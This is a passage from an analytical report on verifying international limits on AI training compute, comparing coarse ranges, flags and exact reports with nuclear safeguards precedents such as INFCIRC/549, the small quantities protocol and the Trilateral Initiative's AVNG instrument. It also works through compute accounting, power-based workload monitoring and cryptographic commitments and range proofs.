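States can also blur a quantity by rounding it. In late 1997 Belgium, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) their policies for managing plutonium. The agency published them in *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1998), better known as INFCIRC/549. Under its guidelines, governments publish their civil plutonium holdings every year.

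The United States rounded its figures for the end of 1997 to the nearest 1,000 kg in the IAEA's *Annual Figures for Holdings of Civil Unirradiated Plutonium*. It rounded to the nearest 100 kg on the following year's form. The Institute for Science and International Security, which follows these declarations, describes 100 kg as the usual rounding for separated plutonium.

Rounding to a fixed unit is the same as using many ranges of equal width. Rounding can hide up to 50 kg of plutonium, so a published figure of 300 kg may be wrong by a sixth, but a figure of 50 tonnes by only a tenth of one percent. Large holders therefore disclose their stocks almost exactly. Equal widths make more sense for plutonium than for compute, because a bomb needs the same amount, 8 kg by the IAEA's working figure, whether it comes from a small stock or a large one. Rounding can hide about six times that amount,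 so other governments can use the published totals to judge the scale of a stockpile, but not to confirm that none of it has gone missing.

If a compute agreement used rounding, it would need to round to significant figures, and lawful and unlawful runs near the limit could then be reported as the same amount. Rounded to one figure, State A's run of 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP becomes 9 × 10^25, but a lawful run of 9.6 × 10^25 and an unlawful run of 1.4 × 10^26 both become 10^26. The drafter could solve this by requiring states to round every lawful amount down, which would in effect put a boundary back at the limit.

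Publishing under INFCIRC/549 is voluntary. The Institute for Science and International Security names the Netherlands, Sweden, Italy, India and Spain as countries that had separated plutonium but did not take part. Britain, France and Germany regularly disclosed their civil stocks of highly enriched uranium as well as plutonium.

### Coarse reports can bring in more states

If participation is voluntary, a less precise report can leave the public better informed. Rick Harbaugh and Eric Rasmusen show this in *Coarse Grades* (2018), a study of why certifiers often publish "pass" instead of a measured score such as 73 out of 100. In their model, a certifier knows each seller's quality exactly, and sellers decide whether to pay for a grade. Under exact grading, sellers of middling quality stay away because a mediocre score is not worth the cost. A coarse grade groups them with somewhat better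 sellers, so more of them apply. The public learns less about sellers who would have applied anyway, but it learns something about those who would otherwise have stayed away. Harbaugh and Rasmusen find that the best coarse scheme reduces uncertainty more than exact grading, and that pass-or-fail grading is sometimes the best scheme.

The earlier example of voluntary disclosure below a limit of 10^26 FLOP works in a similar way. States published their numbers only if they were less than half of what rivals would assume from silence, so every state from 2.5 × 10^25 to the limit stayed silent. Suppose instead that an inspectorate certifies exact numbers up to 2 × 10^25 and a single range from 2 to 5 × 10^25. Rivals assume that a state reporting the range is at its logarithmic middle, 3.2 × 10^25, and that a silent state is between 5 × 10^25 and the limit, with a middle of 7.1 × 10^25. Since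 3.2 is less than half of 7.1, every state in the range now prefers to report. The silent states then span a factor of two instead of four, but states between 2 and 2.5 × 10^25 no longer publish exact figures. The change doesn't affect State B, which still publishes its number, or State A, which still stays silent.

The result matters most when a government is deciding whether to join an agreement or volunteer more than the agreement requires. It also depends on having someone who knows the exact quantity and whom the other parties trust to assign the range. Once reporting is compulsory and every important state has joined, coarse ranges can no longer increase participation, so they need a different justification.

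### When nobody can check the report

Harbaugh and Rasmusen assume a certifier who cannot be fooled. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied the opposite case in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), where a sender knows a number, can lie about it without penalty, and wants the receiver to believe a slightly different one. They found that the sender can credibly convey only which interval the number falls in. An exact number would not be credible because the receiver would expect the sender to shift it slightly. Wide intervals can be credible because falsely reporting the next one would distort the receiver's belief by more than the sender wants.

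Suppose a rival knows that a state's largest run is between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, with every position equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The state wants the rival's estimate to be 1.6 times too low, and dislikes errors in either direction from that target in proportion to their square on the same scale. In the simplest version of Crawford and Sobel's model, the state can then credibly send at most two different messages, with the boundary at 2.5 × 10^25:

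- "Low" leads the rival to estimate 5 × 10^24.
- "High" leads the rival to estimate 5 × 10^25.

A state at the boundary wants the rival to believe 1.6 × 10^25. Both estimates differ from that by a factor of 3.2, so it has no reason to prefer either message. States below the boundary prefer "low" and states above it prefer "high", so both messages are truthful. No arrangement with three messages works. If the state wanted an estimate at least 3.2 times too low, no message would be credible.

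In this model, the "low" interval covers a factor of 25 and the "high" interval a factor of four, because a claim to be low serves the state's interest and the rival has to discount it more.

When reports are verified, an audit can expose a false number, so a state may be able to report an exact quantity and have others believe it. The drafter of an audited clause therefore chooses ranges to protect posture, and can space them equally because the sender's temptation to lie no longer determines the boundaries. Crawford and Sobel's result remains relevant where no audit is possible, for example when a government states how large a run it intends to start next year. Asking for two significant figures in such a forecast would add little that a rival could believe.

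### States A and B in three sets of ranges

In the invented example, half-decade ranges are enough to separate the two states' largest runs. The table also includes factor-of-two ranges, counted down from the limit. The last column uses the same starting belief as before.

| Ranges | State A (9.4 × 10^25 FLOP) | State B (2 × 10^25 FLOP) | Rival's chance that State A is above 90% of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
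| Tenfold | 10^25 to 10^26 | 10^25 to 10^26 | Just under 5% |
| Half-decade | 3.2 × 10^25 to 10^26 | 10^25 to 3.2 × 10^25 | 9% |
| Factor of two | 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^25 | 15% |

A rival can tell from the half-decade report that State B could triple its largest run and still comply. The rival learns much less about State A, because a state at 35% of the limit would file the same report even though it could double its largest run within the limit and State A could not.

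Narrower ranges also make growth easier to see. In the earlier example, a state's largest run doubles each quarter, from 2 to 4 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP. A report in tenfold ranges never changes over this period, and a report in half-decade ranges changes only at the first doubling. With factor-of-two ranges, the report changes every quarter, so a rival can predict the breach.

If the main purpose is to warn of a breach, a drafter could keep the half-decade ranges and split the highest one at 9 × 10^25 FLOP. State A would then have to report that it is within 10% of the limit, and State B's report would stay the same. This works like an extra flag at 90%. Only states near the limit would lose secrecy, and they would have a reason to stop just below the new boundary.

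For clusters, tenfold ranges put State A's registered sites of 60,000 and 20,000 H100-equivalents in the same range as State B's site of 12,000. Half-decade ranges separate the largest site but still group the other two. Suppose the agreement also required each state to report the exact total of all its chips, including those in clusters too small for the register. State B's total would be 12,000, and a rival who knew State B had only one cluster would learn its exact size. State A's total would be 103,300. In half-decade ranges, its two registered sites could add up to anything from about 42,000 to 132,000, so a rival could not tell that 23,300 H100-equivalents were outside the register. If the register gave exact sizes, the rival could calculate that figure by subtraction.

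## Auditing a number and auditing a flag

An inspectorate also audits a quantity report by subtraction. It calculates how much computation the chips could have done in a period, subtracts the amount the party reported, and asks about the difference. A flag contains no amount to subtract, but checking it requires most of the same records.

### Accounting for the chips' time

Compute accounting means checking that declared workloads add up to the capacity of the declared chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a process in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets the verifier confirm the entries, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. A chip-hour is one hour of one chip's time. Such an audit checks whether the declarations are correct and whether they are complete, two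 questions that Baker and colleagues adapt from the IAEA.

For example, suppose State A's two registered clusters contain only H100 chips and State A has reported a quantity for every use.

The inspectorate first counts the chips by comparing the register with the serial numbers in the racks and with records of deliveries and removals, and finds 80,000. Finding sites that State A never declared is a separate problem that requires satellites and intelligence services.

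Over 90 days, or 2,160 hours, 80,000 chips have a capacity of 172.8 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues expect chip-hours to be fairly easy to measure. The industry already bills by them, and an electricity meter on each server can show when the server was active.

The inspectorate then converts the declared workloads into the same unit:

chip-hours used = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

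An H100 can perform 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. At 40% utilisation, State A's largest run of 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP therefore accounts for 66 million chip-hours. The other workloads in this table are invented.

| | Million chip-hours | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of 80,000 chips over 90 days | 172.8 | 100% |
| Largest training run | 66.0 | 38% |
| Smaller training runs and experiments | 30.0 | 17% |
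| Answering users' requests | 55.0 | 32% |
| Idle or under repair | 15.0 | 9% |
| Unexplained remainder | 6.8 | 4% |

The last step is to investigate the remainder. At 40% utilisation, the 6.8 million unexplained chip-hours yield 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the limit. A separate run of that size would be lawful, but if State A had added it to its largest run, that run would have totalled 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP and broken the limit. An unexplained remainder therefore matters more when a declared run is already close to the limit.

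Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectorate first ask for clarification, because some gaps have innocent explanations, and then concentrate its checks on the site in question. The IAEA often responds to an unclear result by repeating a nuclear plant's inventory, which is slow and costly. A compute inspectorate can recount chips, but it can't recount last quarter's chip-hours, so it depends on records made at the time.

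### Sources of error

The inspectorate also has to check the declared FLOP. It can calculate the number from the model's size and training data, or re-run parts of the training and compare the results. Re-running requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Utilisation is harder to establish. Baker and colleagues put it anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the software, and say that there is no simple way to deduce it from measurements. The inspectorate has to assume a figure, and either kind of error has a price:

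- If it assumes 40% and State A's engineers really reached 50%, the largest run took only 52.8 million chip-hours. The other 13.2 million were free for undeclared work of up to 2.35 × 10^25 FLOP, and the account still balances.
- If it assumes 50% and the engineers reached only 40%, State A has told the truth but has another 13.2 million chip-hours that it cannot explain.

A cautious inspectorate assumes a high utilisation figure and accepts some false alarms. To limit these, Baker and colleagues suggest using the best utilisation that developers achieve in practice, which is often around 50% for training, and helping the inspected party reach it.

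The agreement must also settle which operations count. Developers often save memory by having the chips calculate some intermediate results twice. If the chips repeated the whole prediction step, each parameter would take part in about eight operations per token instead of six. State A's run, which is 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP without the repeated operations, would be 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP with them. An estimate based on electricity use would include the repeated operations, while one based on the model's size would not.

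Inspectors can also use electricity to check what kind of work the chips did. Training and answering requests draw power in different patterns, which a sensor outside the chip can record. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current from an AI chip that was idle, training or answering requests. He fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work (idling and answering requests) and used it to flag anything that looked different. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways. When he mixed training with permitted work, continuous monitoring caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

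The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but at that rate separate monitors on 60,000 chips would raise almost 7,000 an hour, so inspectors would have to combine the signals from many chips. The method detects training but doesn't count FLOP, so by itself it could not tell a lawful run of 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP from an unlawful one of 1.1 × 10^26.

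Such tools are still at the research stage. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that they are not ready to deploy. He writes that if states agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites.

### What an unexplained difference proves

Nuclear inspectors have long experience with accounts that don't quite balance. For each area of a plant, the operator measures its stock at the start and end of a period and records what came in and went out:

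unexplained difference = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

This difference is called "material unaccounted for". According to a US Department of Energy glossary, its meaning depends on the kind of material. If the plant handles countable items, such as sealed fuel rods, the difference should be zero, and anything else is a sign of a problem. If it handles material in bulk, such as liquids and powders, some difference is normal because every measurement has an error.

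A compute account includes both a count and an estimate. Chips can be counted exactly, so if a register lists 80,000 and inspectors find 79,990, the ten missing chips need an explanation. Converting workloads into chip-hours gives only an estimate, so a remainder of exactly zero would be suspicious.

The Sellafield plant in Britain shows how large the difference can be in bulk processing. The Huddersfield Examiner reported that an annual audit could not account for about 30 kg of plutonium there, compared with 19 kg in 2003. At 8 kg per bomb, 30 kg is enough for almost four bombs. The operator called the amount a "book figure" that probably came from complex measuring procedures, on a site that processes hundreds of tonnes of nuclear material. edie quotes British Nuclear Fuels as saying that the figures showed gains in some years and losses in others, and that nobody had stolen anything.

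The operator may well have been right, but a balance with errors of this size cannot prove it. Suppose a plant handles five tonnes of plutonium a year and the standard error of its balance is 1%, or 50 kg. Inspectors who accept a false alarm in 5% of honest years must ignore any difference below 1.64 standard errors, or 82 kg. To detect a theft with 95% probability, they need the stolen amount to be as far again above that threshold:

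smallest amount reliably detected ≈ 3.3 × standard error

For this plant, that is 165 kg, about 20 bombs' worth. To detect 8 kg reliably, the standard error would have to be 0.05% of the plutonium handled. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* reports that the IAEA still aims to detect the loss of one bomb's worth, though it no longer applies that goal everywhere. The paper revisits an argument by a researcher named Miller, who thought it reasonable to judge safeguards by whether they meet such goals. A compute agreement would likewise benefit from stating in advance the smallest hidden run the audit must be able to find.

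The same formula gives a better result for compute, at least for now. A separate run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation needs 70 million chip-hours, or 41% of State A's registered capacity. Inspectors could detect it reliably even if the standard error of the account were 12%. A small addition to a declared run is much harder to find. State A's largest run is 6 × 10^24 FLOP below the limit, a gap equal to 2.4% of registered capacity. To detect an addition of that size reliably, inspectors would need a standard error of about 0.7%, so they would do better to examine the run itself than to rely on the total.

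The advantage shrinks as states build more data centres. With ten times the chips, a separate run at the limit would use only 4% of State A's capacity, and the standard error would have to be close to 1%. Baker and colleagues note more generally that a small fraction of all AI compute could fall within the margin of error.

Inspectors can recover some precision by adding up several periods. Over four quarters, random errors partly cancel, so their total only doubles, while the total from a steady diversion quadruples. It therefore matters whether a plant's differences alternate between gains and losses or always have the same sign. Adding up periods does not help with a wrong assumption about utilisation, because that error recurs every quarter.

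### What a count can settle

The claim "No run exceeded 10^26 FLOP" covers everything the chips did. Baker and colleagues distinguish the checks that different rules need. Inspectors only have to count chips and look for undeclared ones to verify a cap on how much compute a party owns. If a rule requires a party to carry out some task, they only have to confirm that task. To verify that a party obeyed a prohibition, they have to account for all the uses that could have broken it.

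A flag on cluster size is therefore easy to audit, unlike a flag on training runs. A quantity report on the largest run also contains a negative claim, that no other run was bigger. But inspectors can test the reported figure of 66 million chip-hours and could find it false. With only the flag, they would know that 80,000 registered chips had 172.8 million chip-hours available, but they would have no reported figure to compare with that total.

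Sometimes the chips could not have broken the limit whatever they did, and inspectors need no account of their use. That is the case for a run within one reporting period if:

number of chips × peak speed of one chip × seconds in the period < limit

For a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a period of 90 days, the largest cluster that meets this condition has 13,000 H100-equivalents.

| | FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation | FLOP in 90 days at full speed | Does a count settle it? |
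|---|---|---|---|
| State A, all 103,300 H100-equivalents | 3.2 × 10^26 | 7.9 × 10^26 | No |
| State A, cluster of 60,000 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^26 | No |
| State A, cluster of 20,000 | 6.2 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 | No |
| State A, cluster of 9,800 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^25 | Yes, if it worked alone |
| State B, all 12,000 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^25 | Yes |

State B's chips could not have completed a run at the limit during the quarter even at full speed, so inspectors can check its flag by counting the chips, which takes an afternoon at one site. State A's chips could have completed three such runs, so a chip count cannot show whether its flag is true, and inspectors need the full account.

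The result for State B depends on the number format. With 8-bit numbers, which roughly double a chip's speed, State B's maximum is 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so it could reach the limit in 90 days with utilisation above 54%. Developers already reach about 50% in training. The drafter should therefore base the calculation on the fastest format that the agreement allows for training, which halves the largest cluster that a count can clear to about 6,500 H100-equivalents.

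State A could also reduce the work by promising not to train on some clusters. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes that checking whether training stays below a given number of FLOP is arguably harder than checking that chips only run permitted models. If the cluster of 20,000 only answered requests, inspectors could monitor it for any sign of training, as in Kimpson's experiment, and keep a full account only for the cluster of 60,000. However, the two activities are becoming harder to separate because, as Baker and colleagues point out, developers increasingly use existing models to generate training data for new ones.

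### Runs that cross the end of a quarter

A training run can last longer than a reporting period. Suppose State B starts a run on the first day of the year and runs it continuously on its whole cluster at 40% utilisation. The run reaches 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP by the end of the first quarter and 7.4 × 10^25 by the end of the second, then passes 10^26 on day 244, in the third quarter. In each of the three quarters, a chip count would have correctly shown that the cluster could not perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

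Even at full speed, State B's cluster needs 97 days to reach the limit. The chip count is therefore conclusive only for runs that lasted 97 days or less, and it does not show when a run began.

Nuclear accounts avoid this mistake by including the opening stock. Unused chip-hours cannot be stored, but a partly trained model carries forward all the computation that went into it. A compute account needs an opening balance for each unfinished run:

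total for the run = FLOP carried over + FLOP in this period

The flag should likewise cover the whole run from its start, including a run still under way when the party signs. Inspectors cannot derive the balance from the hardware, so a party that reports only flags would then have to disclose it to them or let them read it from the logs. The agreement must also say where the count starts if a developer continues training an existing model. The MIRI draft gives post-training its own, lower limit, so the old and new computation do not have to be added together.

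A drafter could instead lengthen the period used in the count. With a 180-day period, the largest cluster that a count can clear falls to 6,500 H100-equivalents in 16-bit format, and State B no longer qualifies. With a full year, the maximum falls to about 3,200.

### The small quantities protocol

The IAEA once excused states with little nuclear material from most reporting. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept the agency's safeguards, a system of declarations and inspections. The agency's spokesman, Mark Gwozdecky, told PBS (2005) that it wanted to bring in small countries with no nuclear industry without imposing needless accounting on them. From 1974 it offered a small quantities protocol to states that had little or no nuclear material and none in a nuclear facility. The protocol suspended most of the detailed procedures while a state stayed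 below set amounts. According to UN News' *UN atomic watchdog strengthens safeguards against diversion of nuclear material*, these states could hold small amounts of nuclear material without reporting them.

The exemption applied only while a state stayed below the limits, but it suspended the reports and inspections that could have shown whether the state was still below them.

By 2005 the protocol was in force in 76 states. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, writes that the agency's safeguards report for 2003 first noted the shortcomings. The protocol was too easy to qualify for and suspended too much. In June 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors, on which selected member states sit, agreed that it was a weakness in the safeguards system. American officials called it "a relic", according to PBS. The Board could have abolished it, but on 20 September decided to keep it in a stricter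 form. IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) lists the changes:

- A state that has a nuclear facility, or has decided to build one, can no longer use the protocol.
- Every state must give an initial report on its nuclear material, and must provide design information as soon as it decides to build a facility.
- The agency may carry out inspections.

Regular paperwork stayed light under the revised text, which lets a state combine its reports on changes to its holdings into one a year. The Board decided to approve only the new version from then on, but a state that already had the old version would keep it unless it agreed to a replacement. In 2022 VCDNP was still explaining to such states why they should replace it.

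A compute agreement that treated a "no" as a reason not to inspect would repeat the original mistake in a more serious form. The protocol was meant for states with almost nothing to inspect, but State A could sign its flag while owning enough chips for three runs at the limit. State B is closer to the intended case because its capacity is small and a count can confirm that.

The comparison is also weaker because the old protocol removed inspections along with reports. A drafter who uses a flag can ask for a one-line report and keep every right of access.

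The rule about planned facilities is worth copying because it ends the exemption when a state decides to build, before the new plant can hold any material. A compute agreement could excuse State B from a full account while it has fewer than 13,000 H100-equivalents, or whatever threshold the count supports, and require notice as soon as State B orders chips that would take it above that threshold.

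### Reporting shares of compute

Two proposals from November 2026 would have AI companies publish how they divide their compute, as percentages. Their aim is to let companies slow down AI development and prove to competitors that they have done so. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, made the general case, and Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a method a week later:

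1. The company logs every workload with its chip-hours, the type of chip, the user or owner, and details such as the model or data.
2. It converts different chips into a common unit and estimates how much compute was idle. AI systems and staff then sort the workloads by whether they helped to make AI more capable.
3. It publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of about 30 projects that it classed as not adding to capabilities.
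4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

In the example, research and development that adds to capabilities takes 64% of the compute, and serving customers takes 19%. Another 2% serves customers but also feeds back into training. Safeguards against misuse take 4%, other research takes 4%, and the remaining 7% is idle.

Companies already publish something similar for investors. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic divided its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 by use. Most went to research and development, and the company estimates that less than a third went to serving customers. These are shares of spending, which need not match shares of FLOP. Dean and Larsen still recommend financial disclosures as one place for the new reports, because a company can be liable for false statements in such disclosures.

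Reporting compute use as a share conceals its scale. If States A and B both reported 64% for research and development, State A would have used 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days and State B 2.4 × 10^25, assuming 40% utilisation throughout. Rivals who can estimate the size of the clusters from satellite images can still work out the scale by multiplying the share by the capacity. A share also cannot show compliance with a limit on single runs, because State A's 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP could be two runs at the limit or a hundred small ones. Shares are better suited to rules such as a cap on the percentage of compute that a company may use to make AI more capable.

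The auditor has about as much work as with a quantity report. Lifland divides it into two checks: that the compute the auditor can see follows the claimed allocation, and that the company has no other compute. Both require the totals that the published report leaves out. One source of error matters less. Overestimating the speed of every chip by 10% affects the part and the whole equally, so the share stays the same. Misjudging one type of chip relative to another can still change the share, so Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios.

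Dean and Larsen argue that the basic method, the four steps above, is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that adding further measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditor. Larsen and Dean (2026) say in their introduction to the proposal on the AI Futures Project blog that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

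Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the rule. If the 6% is a share of all compute, the error for State A would be 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That is too little for a separate run at the limit, but three times the gap between its largest run and the limit. A state with more than about 540,000 H100-equivalents could fit an entire run of 10^26 FLOP within a 6% error every quarter. If a rule capped research and development at 20% of compute, for example, the same audit could at worst show only whether the true share was below 26%.

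### Filing a flag and keeping the records

Numbers are easier to audit than flags when inspectors have only the report to work with. An agreement can remove this advantage by requiring only a flag in the report and giving inspectors the right to see the underlying records on site. The revised small quantities protocol similarly combines brief reports with a right to inspect.

This combination leaves the parties less to argue about. Suppose State A reports 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP and inspectors, using a different estimate of utilisation, arrive at 9.1 × 10^25. Both figures are lawful, but a hostile government could accuse State A of a false declaration. A flag from State A would have been true on either figure. State B's flag would remain true even if its own estimate were too low by a factor of four. Reporting an exact number gives a party a second way to violate the agreement, by getting the number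 wrong, and when a run is far from the limit, such a violation is weak evidence that the party is dangerous.

With a flag, there is also less to leak. A quantity report passes through ministries and the inspectorate, and each copy can reach someone who should not have it. The logs used to check a flag can stay in the data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest following the IAEA's practice, in which inspectors read measuring devices on site while the owner watches. Lifland, too, regards publication as desirable but less necessary than verification. The inspectors still learn the number, so this protects a party from its rivals only if the inspectors do not work for those rivals.

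Filing a flag instead of a number lets State A disclose less, but it doesn't reduce the audit work, because inspectors need the full account either way. A flag also makes records easier to falsify, because a party that hasn't committed to a number before inspectors arrive could wait until they ask for records and then write logs to fit what the inspectors already know.

The right to see records is therefore of little use unless the party makes them while the work is under way and cannot alter them later. In Kimpson's experiment, an incomplete reference recording made the monitor raise constant alarms, so the fault was obvious. But if the operator had secretly run training during the recording, the monitor could miss hidden training afterwards and raise no alarm. On the day it signs the flag, a party could give the inspectorate a sealed copy of its logs, or a short digital fingerprint that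 would no longer match if anyone changed them. This would guard against later changes, but inspectors would still have to check that the logs were honest when the party made them.

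## Proving a flag without disclosing the number

Inspectors who check a flag against sealed logs still learn the number. To keep it from them too, a party has to prove that the number is below the limit without revealing it. Nuclear negotiators tried to do this in the 1990s with a measuring instrument. Cryptographers can now do it with arithmetic, but the result is reliable only if the party enters accurate numbers.

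### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a plan to place plutonium from dismantled weapons under permanent international monitoring. The agency had to confirm that each sealed container held weapons plutonium, but the details of the contents were secret, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help others build weapons. Shea (2001), who headed the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that the parties considered every possible measurement method and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

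The parties therefore agreed on an instrument that would make the full measurement and show inspectors only whether each result was above or below an unclassified reference value. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, list the three properties, or attributes, that it had to confirm:

- The container holds plutonium.
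- The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as in weapons plutonium.
- The mass of plutonium is above an agreed threshold.

The third attribute is a flag showing whether a hidden quantity exceeds a minimum, whereas a compute limit sets a maximum. A state can prove that a container holds more than 2 kg without accounting for anything else it owns. But proving that its recorded computation is below 10^26 FLOP shows very little if the state left some computation out of the record.

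### The instrument and its demonstrations

The instrument is called the AVNG. An operator closes the container inside a shielded chamber. One detector records the energies of the gamma rays, which show the isotopes present. A second counts neutrons, and the computers combine both sets of data to calculate the mass. An information barrier, a set of technical and administrative measures, keeps secret data from the inspector and keeps the host from interfering with the equipment. The only output is a row of red and green lights. The design has no hard drives and holds secret data only in memory that loses its contents without power. If anyone opens the system during a secret measurement, a watchdog circuit cuts the power.

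Inspectors also need a way to test the machine, so the AVNG has an open mode that measures unclassified samples and displays the full data. In secure mode it shows only the lights. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues explain in *AVNG Authentication Features* that one computer tracks which mode is on and a separate one does the measuring, with no channel from the first to the second. The measuring computer therefore cannot measure test samples correctly and treat secret ones differently, provided the host built it to the agreed design.

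American experts showed a first prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999 and a second, which measured six attributes, the following summer. VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons institute in Sarov, built the AVNG. According to Smith's *AVNG*, the United States paid for it.

VNIIEF demonstrated the AVNG in June 2009, with a mass threshold of 2 kg. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that a 3.5 kg sample of weapons-type plutonium produced three green lights. Two 1 kg samples, and a decoy that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium, also produced the correct patterns. The operators then filled in the groove that marked the container of one 1 kg sample as unclassified, and measured that sample again in secure mode. A fourth sample, of 2 kg with a ratio of 0.10, lay on both thresholds, but they don't describe measuring it.

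The American observers sat in a conference room outside the secure area and each afternoon watched a video of that morning's work. To check that the video was genuine, they handed over an unpredictable object each day, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in the recording.

### Why nobody put it into use

The Trilateral Initiative had ended seven years before the demonstration. Shea recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the two governments were close to a model agreement in November 2001, but that the new Bush and Putin administrations were less interested. In 2002 they declared the project a success and closed it, leaving each state to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014) reports that those negotiations never took place.

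Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, also puts the loss of political will first. He adds three questions the parties had not settled: how to make sure the equipment could be trusted, who would pay, and when material counted as irreversibly removed from weapons use. One unofficial estimate put the cost at $10 million a year, which is small for a nuclear programme. Mayhew thinks the parties could probably have resolved all three with more time.

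Assessments of how close they were differ, but are compatible because they apply different standards. The project's working group reported in 2002 that it had found no technical problem that would prevent verification. It was asking whether the instrument could do the job without leaking secrets. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, write that after thirty years of research no such system has satisfied both host and inspector. They also require the inspector to have high confidence in the result.

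The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing (certification), and the inspector must be sure that its lights reflect a real measurement (authentication). Whoever builds the device has the advantage. A host who also owns the weapon and controls the room can design "a machine that always gives you a green light", as Glaser says in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019). Shea expected that the host country would have to manufacture the instruments. Mayhew notes that if the IAEA had supplied them, the host might have tested them by secret methods, rejected them without giving a reason and never returned them.

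For the AVNG, the two countries relied on joint design, sealed test samples and some choice by the observers over what to measure next. Thron and colleagues say that such steps add confidence but don't generally produce certainty. Kütt and Glaser built a simpler prototype around the 6502, a 1970s processor with about 4,200 transistors. Researchers have completely mapped the processor's circuits, and nobody in the 1970s would have planted a fault in it to cheat a weapons inspection decades later. The prototype could distinguish radiation sources within two to three minutes.

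This approach doesn't carry over to AI chips, because an H100 has 80 billion transistors, about 19 million times as many as a 6502. Cryptography reduces what both sides have to trust, since each can check the mathematics on its own computer.

### Committing to a number

A cryptographic commitment fixes a number without showing it. The party publishes a code calculated from the number, and can later reveal the number and let others check that it matches. A Pedersen commitment, a common kind, uses this formula:

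commitment = remainder of (g^value × h^r) after division by p

Both sides know g, h and p. The party chooses a new secret random number r for each commitment.

Suppose State A had spread its largest run over three clusters, which performed 40, 30 and 24 units of 10^24 FLOP. With g = 4, h = 9 and p = 1,019, the commitments are:

| | Units of 10^24 FLOP (secret) | Random number (secret) | Commitment (public) |
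|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | 40 | 11 | 761 |
| Second cluster | 30 | 25 | 23 |
| Third cluster | 24 | 7 | 387 |
| Total | 94 | 43 | 368 |

The inspectorate sees only the last column. It multiplies 761 × 23 × 387, divides by 1,019 and gets a remainder of 368. Multiplying powers of the same base adds their exponents, so 368 is a commitment to 94 with the random number 43, although the inspectorate knows neither 94 nor 43.

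The commitment, 368, hides the total because it fits every total from 0 to 508 equally well. For each total, some random number produces 368, and for a total of 20 that number is 432. Even with unlimited computing power, the inspectorate could not tell from 368 whether the total was State A's 94 or State B's 20.

The commitment binds State A only as long as State A cannot find 432. If it found 432, it could claim that its total had been 20 all along. With numbers this small, a laptop can find 432 immediately. Real systems use numbers with more than 70 digits, and there is no known practical method for finding the equivalent of 432 on an ordinary computer. Morais, Koens and colleagues (2019) warn in *A Survey on Zero Knowledge Range Proofs and Applications* that quantum computers would remove this protection. A party with a powerful enough quantum computer could forge proofs. It still couldn't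 read a rival's old totals from the commitments, because each commitment would fit every possible total.

### Proving that the total is below the limit

The limit of 10^26 FLOP is 100 units. The inspectorate can calculate a commitment to the gap between the limit and the total by dividing 4^100 by 368 in the same arithmetic. The result is 373, because 4^100 and 373 × 368 both leave a remainder of 718 after division by 1,019. State A knows the gap is 6 but has to prove only that it is not negative.

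It does this with a range proof, which shows that a committed number lies in a given interval. A simple version works with binary digits:

1. State A writes 6 as seven binary digits, 0000110, which stand for 4 + 2.
2. It commits to each digit separately, choosing the random numbers so that the seven commitments will combine correctly.
3. It proves that each commitment contains either 0 or 1, without revealing which.
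4. The inspectorate combines the seven commitments with the weights 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and checks that the result is 373.

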